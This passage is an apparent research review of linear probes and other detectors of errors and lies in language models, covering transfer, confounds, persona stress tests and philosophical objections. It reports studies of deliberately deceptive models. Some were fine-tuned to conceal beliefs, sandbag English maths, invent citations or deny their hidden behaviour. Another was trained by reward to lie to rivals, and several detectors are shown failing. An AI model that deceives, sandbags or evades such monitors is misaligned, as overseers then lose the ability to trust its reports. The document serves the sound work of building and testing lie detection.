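| Method | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a different set, most pairs | 0.72–0.88 | 0.75–0.93 |
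| Trained on the same set, best layer | 0.82–0.87 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | – | 0.74–0.81 |

The transferred detector clearly beats semantic entropy at the upper end of its range and does about as well at the lower end. Semantic entropy takes more compute per question because it requires sampling several answers.

Six of the 12 pairs of training and test sets involve only short factual questions, the kind that also transferred well in the two earlier studies. The other six involve the MMLU-Pro exam. Most of the 12 pairs fall within the range in the table, so at least some transfer to or from MMLU-Pro must have worked too.

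The high scores from the question alone suggest that much of the signal that transfers reflects the model's lack of relevant knowledge. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their method can detect errors caused by missing knowledge, but not false facts learned from bad training data or mistakes in reasoning.

The detector gave good results on each of the four sets when trained on all of them together, which shows that one detector can serve several tasks. This doesn't test transfer, because the training data include the test task.

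### How orthogonal probes can have a direction in common

A single probe can serve two tasks even if the probes trained on each task have weights at right angles to each other. An example with hidden states of only two numbers shows how.

Suppose that in trivia, wrong answers average 2 higher than right ones on both numbers. In mathematics, wrong answers average 2 higher on the first number but 2 lower on the second. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 1. The best weights are then (1, 1) for trivia and (1, −1) for mathematics. These are orthogonal, because

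1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the first number. The table gives the AUROC of all three probes.

| Weights | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The first number signals errors in both tasks, but the trivia probe is useless on mathematics because the second number worsens its predictions there as much as the first improves them. Training on both tasks together would give the weights (1, 0), since the second number doesn't improve predictions overall.

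However, a direction that works for both tasks doesn't prove that they share a signal. The weights (1, 0) are also half the sum of the other two probes' weights. The table would look the same if trivia and mathematics each had a separate signal and the joint probe added the two. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test the joint probe on a third task that it wasn't trained on. If the first number is a general sign of error, the probe should work there too.

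### General and task-specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that models contain both kinds of direction, as well as others that work for some groups of tasks. In their main experiments, they give the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts from fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behavior. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds, in true and false versions.

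Probes trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the other four. However, the researchers chose the layer by its performance on these same five sets, which makes the result look somewhat better than it otherwise would. The same model also wrote most of the statements, so the false ones may share some feature of style.

The probes did little better than guessing on two other sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One set consists of statements made under an instruction to act dishonestly. For the other, Llama answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again after a user claiming expertise stated a preferred answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie, even when the model's first answer was wrong and the user's was right. Because this label differs from an error label, the poor result on this set is only indirect evidence about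 error detection.

A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single set. To count the directions that work across the sets, Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the hidden states and trained another on what remained. They found five directions this way, all with high accuracy across the sets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading.

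They then removed these directions, and others shared by groups of sets, and trained a new probe on each set. Each probe was still accurate on its own set but close to chance on the others. So, at least for the data in this experiment, the same hidden states contain both general and task-specific directions.

The study also offers a better way to compare two probes. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every number in the hidden state equal importance, although some hardly vary. The researchers weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

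cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) on two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.0001. The ordinary cosine between the weights is −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree. The weighted cosine is 0.998, because the second number varies too little to affect the scores much.

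The weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on that dataset and is nearly perfect there. A probe whose scores closely match that one's will also do well. The measure explains why a probe transfers, but it can't predict transfer to an unlabeled task, because computing it requires a probe trained on that task.

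Transfer also depends on the target model's training. In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, before chat training, probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.59 and 0.62. An operator who replaces a model with a further-trained version therefore can't assume that transfer will stay the same, even after refitting the probe.

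### How far the results conflict

Some of the apparent conflict comes from training probes on different mixes of tasks. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their tasks, it scored only slightly below the seven separate probes. This agrees with the results of joint training in the spectrum study and in *DRIFT*. The poor results came from leaving the test task out of training, whereas all the joint probes were trained on the tasks they were tested on.

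More varied training data may help even then. Ying and colleagues cite an earlier study in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percent of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) also improved greatly on LAMBADA after they added several tasks to the training data, but those tasks included LAMBADA, so the result doesn't show transfer to a new task. Six datasets may be too few, or too unlike the seventh, for a probe to transfer well.

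In the spectrum study, probes transferred from logic to fiction, while in the orthogonality study, Azizian and colleagues could not get reliable transfer between biology and general knowledge. Model size seems unlikely to explain this remaining difference. The main model in the spectrum study has 70 billion parameters, but the researchers on that study found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which was also used in the orthogonality study.

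The kind of answer seems a more likely cause. The spectrum study uses five kinds of short statement, all supplied to the model rather than generated by it, and each false statement has a true counterpart. A model's own errors in biology and in arithmetic arise in different ways, and a probe can score well within one task by recognizing which questions are hard. Neither study compares supplied answers with the model's own on the same questions, so this explanation is untested.

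### Thresholds on a new task

AUROC can overstate how well a probe would transfer in use, because it measures only how well the probe ranks answers, and an operator also needs a threshold. Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters, and that the difference between right and wrong answers is small by comparison. A probe's scores on a new task may therefore all be too high or too low, even if their order is right.

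The researchers tested this by training probes on six tasks and trying to accept no more than 30 percent of the wrong answers on the seventh. The simplest method used the probe's default threshold. Another, called *conformal prediction*, set the threshold using the scores of wrong answers in separate calibration data. This guarantees that the limit holds on average, but only if new wrong answers have scores similar to those in the calibration data. A third method also allowed for differences between tasks.

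| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the average share of wrong answers that get through within the limit, but on some tasks nearly half or more get through. The version for several tasks keeps errors low by rejecting about three-quarters of the right answers. Few operators would accept that, and labeling a few hundred answers from the new task would probably be better.

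### Changes of language

Singh tested whether probes trained on Hindi or English work on Hinglish, in which speakers mix the two languages within a sentence. The models answered questions about a passage. A program made the Hinglish versions from 2,242 Hindi questions and passages by replacing up to about 40 percent of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. An answer counted as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer.

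The layer was the best one for the training language, so the choice didn't use the Hinglish labels. The table gives AUROC on Hinglish at the last answer token.

| Model | Right answers in Hinglish | Probe trained on English | Probe trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4% | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.9% | 0.934 | 0.964 |
| Mistral 7B | under 1% | 0.939 | 0.991 |

The Hindi-trained probes could have achieved these high scores partly by recognizing questions, because every Hinglish question is an altered version of a Hindi question in their training data. The highest score is the least reliable, because Mistral gave at most 22 right answers in Hinglish.

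The English-trained probes provide a better test, but oddly, they scored higher on Hinglish (0.88 to 0.94 across both token positions) than probes trained and tested on English did on English (0.77 to 0.84). The labeling may explain this. If a model answers correctly in a different language or script from the reference, the two share no words and the answer counts as wrong. A probe could then score well by detecting the language of the answer. Native speakers would need to check a sample of the labels to rule this out.

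Singh also describes work by Alvi and colleagues, who trained their multi-layer classifier on English and report strong transfer to French, Bangla and Amharic. Amharic belongs to a different language family from English, so the result is encouraging for multilingual use. Neither study tests probes on code-mixed text that people wrote.

### Unfinished answers and answers from a passage

A detector may also have to judge an answer before the model has finished it. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a detector on complete MMLU-Pro answers, which often include several steps of reasoning, and tested it on the beginnings of answers. AUROC rose steadily as the detector saw more of the answer, but it was only 0.049 higher for the full text than for the first 5 percent of the tokens. A detector trained on finished answers can therefore give an early warning, probably because much of its score comes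 from the question.

Moving from facts in the model's memory to facts in a supplied passage is a bigger step, because an error is then a claim the passage doesn't support, which may still be true. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on true and false statements also worked on science questions with a supporting passage, yes/no questions about a passage, and news summaries. But the good and bad summaries came from different datasets, so a difference in style could have helped the probes.

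In *Grounding Probes*, by contrast, probes trained on answers from memory did much worse than probes trained on answers from passages. Probes can also fail to transfer between tasks that all supply the source. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on one or two of three tasks (summaries, conversations and restaurant descriptions), and according to Azizian and colleagues, those probes did not generalize to another of the tasks.

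## Tests that separate truth from what usually accompanies it

A probe that fails on a new task may never have measured correctness. Right and wrong answers usually differ in other ways. The wrong ones may be longer, less probable or written in a different style, come from harder questions, or break an instruction. A property that accompanies correctness in the training data is a *confound*. A probe that relies on one can do well on similar data but fail on data where the confound no longer accompanies correctness.

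How much a confound matters depends on what the probe is for. An operator who wants to flag errors in trivia answers can use a probe that detects hard questions, as long as the model keeps getting the same kinds of question wrong. But someone who claims that the probe detects what the model represents as true has to rule out question difficulty and every other confound.

### Simple checks and what they miss

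One check is to see how well the confound does on its own. Suppose wrong answers average 12 tokens and right answers 8, both with a normal spread and a standard deviation of 4. A detector that only counts tokens then has an AUROC of

Φ((12 − 8) / √(4² + 4²)) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that scores 0.80 on these answers has hardly improved on counting. A probe that scores 0.95 has clearly found something more, but length may still contribute to its score. To remove that contribution, researchers can compare only wrong and right answers of the same length. Comparing only answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, removes question difficulty in the same way.

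A second check is to train the probe on shuffled labels, much as in the 2019 test by Hewitt and Liang described earlier. If researchers repeat the whole procedure this way, including the choice of layer, AUROC should average 0.5. A higher average means that the procedure inflates scores, for example by picking the layer on the test set. However, a probe that reads only length passes this check, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as well as to truth.

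A third check replaces the language model's weights with random ones. Bao and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probes therefore rely on something the model learned in training, not just on the statements' wording. But training also teaches a model which sentences are probable, so this check can't show whether the probes detect truth or likelihood.

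### Reversing the confound

The most informative check uses data in which the confound runs against truth. Suppose a probe's score is

s = aE + bC + noise

where E is +1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one, and C is +1 for an answer that breaks an instruction and −1 for one that follows it. If every wrong answer in the training data breaks an instruction, E and C are always equal, and the data can't determine how much of the score comes from each. With a = 1, b = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the wrong answers score 6 higher on average and AUROC is almost 1.

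Now suppose every wrong answer in the test data follows the instruction and every right answer breaks it. The wrong answers score 2 lower on average, and AUROC falls to 0.08. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means that the confound outweighs correctness in the probe's score. The probe may still respond to correctness, and even if it doesn't, the hidden states may contain information about it.

### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

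Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues took this approach in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). They put 1,486 yes/no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from the Harry Potter books. This gave 8,916 responses.

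The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's usual answer, even if it agreed with the persona. The models could therefore have corrected these false answers, unlike most of the errors discussed so far.

In these responses, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting only which prompt was used. The researchers therefore added a *shared-persona* condition, in which both answers follow the persona prompt. The instruction to be a flat-earther now precedes both the answer that the Earth is round and the answer that it is flat. The true answer is now less probable than the false one and departs from the assigned role.

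Three further tests each reverse one confound:

- **Likelihood.** A scoring rule in the prompt rewards false answers, and a series of earlier rounds contains mostly false ones. The model then gives the next false answer a higher probability than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The false answer matches her belief.
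- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]", so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

The researchers tested eight earlier linear probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe of their own. The table gives AUROC for Llama and identifies each probe by its training data. "Own prompt" means each answer follows the prompt that produced it.

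| Training data | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
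| Characters with a motive to deceive or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
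| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on at least one of the three confound tests, usually the one for compliance. The probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Inserting answers that the model wouldn't have given after that prompt doesn't explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt.

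### How the new probe's training data differ

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression on the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's turn. Its training data include true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in affirmative and negated form. The researchers also add an important set of *forced-opposite* questions. In one, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. They insert "Yes" as the answer in one copy and "No" in another, and label each answer by whether it is factually correct.

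In these examples, the wrong answer follows the instruction and gets more than 99 percent of the probability that the model divides between the two words. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would label them backwards, so training on them reduces the probe's reliance on both. When the researchers added only forced-opposite questions about the cities and Spanish words already in the training data, the shared-persona score on Llama rose from 0.885 to 0.975, so the improvement didn't come from the extra topic, chemical elements.

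On all three models, the new probe averaged at least 0.900 across the personas, both with the original prompts and in the shared-persona condition. Some individual personas scored lower, such as the wizard on Gemma 3, at 0.693. Fictional personas were the hardest, perhaps because the training text describes their worlds thoroughly.

The perfect scores on the confound tests are less impressive because the researchers designed the training data to remove these confounds. These confounds also explain only part of the failures with personas. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but 0.171 in the shared-persona condition. On Llama, the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 for compliance but 0.901 with the shared persona. Its lowest persona average on any model was 0.885, only slightly below the new probe's. Some other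 confound must contribute to the failures, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test answer length, style or question difficulty, which are probably more important for detecting ordinary errors.

### When two labels agree on every training example

In the extreme case, nothing in the training data distinguishes truth from something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit. The model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

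| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the task prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the two labels are identical. A probe trained only on ally trials to find the true bit is therefore the same probe as one trained to find the prescribed answer. For rivals, each label is the opposite of the other, so every pair that the probe ranks correctly for one label is wrong for the other. This gives

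AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the model then gave the false answer in every rival trial. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival trials, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The true bit could still be read from the same hidden states, since a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

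The comparison has some weaknesses. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled deceptive ones, which an operator may not have before catching a model in a lie. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe trained on both kinds of trial scored at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. But in that version the model deceived rivals only some of the time.

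The problem can also arise without any special training. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, one probe was fitted on the prompt under test and another on a different prompt. Both scored perfectly on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Nobody could have told which probe to trust from their scores on data like the training data.

Even neutral wording can change the direction a probe learns. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained with no prompt, with an instruction to judge truth, and with two control prompts of the same token length. In most layers, even the control prompts gave directions with low cosine similarity to the one learned with no prompt, though the instruction to judge truth changed the direction more. Researchers who compare prompts should therefore report scores both for a single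 probe applied unchanged to every prompt and for probes refitted to each prompt.

### Mistakes and lies

In the persona experiments, the model gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly, but an error detector also has to catch mistakes the model can't correct. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, where "belief" means roughly what the model represents as true. This is broader than the everyday sense because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. The table shows four reasons a model might call New Haven the capital of Connecticut, and all four lead to the same error label.

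| Reason | What the model represents about the answer | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
| It has no information and guesses | No clear assessment | No |
| It learned the mistake from its training text | True | No |
| A prompt tells it to deceive, and it can recall "Hartford" | False | Yes |
| Fine-tuning taught it to give this reply automatically | Possibly no assessment | Unclear |

A perfect lie detector would flag only the third case. It would miss the firmly held false belief in the second, because the model represents that answer as true. Better access to the model's beliefs wouldn't help, because the belief itself is wrong. A self-probe could still catch the error by detecting something that accompanies such errors, such as a topic on which the model is unreliable. Otherwise, detection requires a source with better information, such as a document or a more capable model. This fits the weak results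 that Orgad et al. and Cheang et al. found for mistakes that a model makes repeatedly or bases on real associations.

Removing confounds can therefore help a lie detector but hurt an error detector. A lie detector should not respond to question difficulty, because a model can lie about easy questions and be honest about hard ones. But difficulty is often one of the best signs of an error, so an error detector that no longer used it might catch fewer errors.

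Even the third case is uncertain when the prompt assigns a role, because the model might represent the false statement as true while playing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines this using falsehoods people once believed. It warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, since an old misconception is more plausible than an ordinary false statement. Ghosh's persona experiment, described earlier, has the same problem.

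Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without making false statements. A detector that checks only for falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

### Models trained to conceal what they believe

In a June 2026 study, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute compared lies that models told on instruction with lies that models had learned through training. To study instructed lies, they gave trivia questions to 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The prompts gave the models varied reasons to lie or be honest.

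The study tested four detectors. Two are linear probes that also appear in the persona table. One was trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other, introduced in this study, was trained on replies to "Did you lie?" The third detector is a classifier trained on the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when it is asked 50 unrelated yes/no questions after its answer. The fourth is another language model that reads the target model's written reasoning and answer and judges whether it lied.

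All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general index of capability. Part of this trend may arise because the honest and dishonest answers followed different prompts. A detector could score better by recognizing an instruction to lie, and more capable models may represent such instructions more clearly. The shared-persona results make this a serious possibility for the "Did you lie?" probe.

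For lies learned through training, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters into 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviors. One kind assumed that the user was a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. Others invented citations in answers about AI safety or avoided helping with requests that could harm animals.

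A model that has merely learned to deny something may not be lying, so the researchers looked for evidence of the concealed belief. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief mattered indirectly. For example, a model that assumed the user was a woman chose the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. The models built on the newer Qwen showed the intended assumption in 78 percent of these tests.

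The table compares performance on the two kinds of lie for the detectors that use hidden states or output probabilities. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The balanced accuracy figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
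|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on the trained models. The first probe did worse partly because of its threshold. Its scores still ranked lies above honest answers moderately well, but the threshold separated them barely better than guessing. The researchers had set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses. They might have found a better threshold with labeled examples from the new setting.

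The causes seem to differ between detectors. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make a model conceal the user's gender, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its later drop. The other two detectors were near chance with the prompt, which suggests that they couldn't detect this kind of concealment even without fine-tuning.

The language model that judged the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But this judge had an advantage because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. This problem is hard to avoid, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some form of lie detection. A model that kept its belief out of its written reasoning would be harder to detect and to include in such a test.

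Asking the model directly can also work well. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reports an average AUROC of 0.82 when models classified their own statements, including lies they had learned through fine-tuning. Training a model to be more honest before using it as the classifier worked best, reaching 0.88. However, these models hadn't learned to defend their lies when used as lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues trained their models to deny their hidden behavior, so asking them would probably work less well.

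### The objections of Levinstein and Herrmann

Some critics doubt that any probe trained on labeled statements can isolate what a model believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on affirmative statements, using the 33-billion-parameter version of the first-generation Llama. The classifier was 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, a topic held out of training, but only 37 to 41 percent on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the affirmative scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53 to 60 percent.

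Their first conceptual objection is that people can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence. Among such statements, truth coincides almost exactly with other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, or accepted by scientists. A probe that detects one of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. Reversing the link between truth and another property can rule out some of these alternatives, as the forced-opposite questions do for obedience. But nobody can build a labeled set of facts that no person has any way of knowing, so some alternatives will always remain.

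This is a strong objection to using a probe to settle questions that people can't answer. It matters much less when checking a chatbot's answers against a reference, because agreement with accepted sources is close to what the operator wants to detect.

Another objection is that a probe can use a model's hidden states to estimate the probability of an error without that estimate being the model's own. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing the uncle's predictions, this person can make accurate forecasts that depend entirely on the uncle but don't express his beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the model must also use the information before one can call it a belief. The objection applies to claims about belief and lying but not to error detection, because the reversed forecasts are still accurate.

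They also doubt that training without labels would help. The method they examine, contrast-consistent search, takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to minimize

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes it when neither is near 0. A probe can avoid both penalties without any information about truth by giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. In tests, the probes mostly learned to recognize negation, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. More consistency rules wouldn't solve the problem, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to 1.

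### Replies to these objections

Bao and colleagues reply that the failures on negation came from the language model rather than the probe, because their own probes transferred to negated statements better in more capable models. This weakens the experimental case against probes. The conceptual objection still holds, because a probe that works on negated statements could still be detecting whether scientists accept a statement rather than whether it is true.

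Levinstein and Herrmann call whether language models have beliefs an empirical question, and argue that internal estimates of truth could help a model predict text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) then proposed four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. The representation should track the truth (accuracy), be logically consistent (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use).

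Mendozza and Søgaard tested these conditions in 2026. Larger models did well on accuracy and use, and training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results support the view that models have something like beliefs on some philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays. A particular probe still may not measure those beliefs in a new setting, and probes failed in this way in the persona and compliance tests.

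### An argument from Tarski's theorem

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, raises a broader objection from logic. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't contain its own complete definition of truth. Jansma applies this idea to probes with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

A probe can't correctly judge the sentence "The probe's verdict on this sentence is FALSE." If the verdict is TRUE, the sentence is false, because it says the verdict is FALSE. If the verdict is FALSE, the sentence is true, because it describes the verdict correctly. The probe is wrong either way, so no probe can give the right verdict on every English sentence.

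Jansma also tried this on a small probe for Qwen3.5 4B, trained on 120 labeled sentences. The probe was 94 percent accurate on 36 new sentences, but its scores on paradoxical sentences varied widely. It correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself without creating a paradox.

Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 partly solves the problem. If "This sentence is not true" has degree x, it should also have degree 1 − x, and x = 0.5 satisfies both. But this doesn't work for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If the score is below 0.5, the sentence is fully true and should get 1. If the score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should get 0, so no score is consistent. Allowing only statements whose truth changes smoothly with the score would exclude such sentences, but English has no such restriction.

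The argument is sound, but it has little to do with hidden states or directions. It applies equally to anything that must label every sentence true or false, including sentences about the label itself, whether that is a nonlinear classifier, a search engine or a human fact-checker. It does not show that fact-checking is impossible.

One reply is to limit the probe to statements that don't mention its own scores, much as Tarski defined truth for one language from within a richer one. A probe could also leave paradoxical sentences unscored, though this would leave some true ones unmarked. Either way, the theorem doesn't limit how accurately a probe can classify the answer "Hartford".
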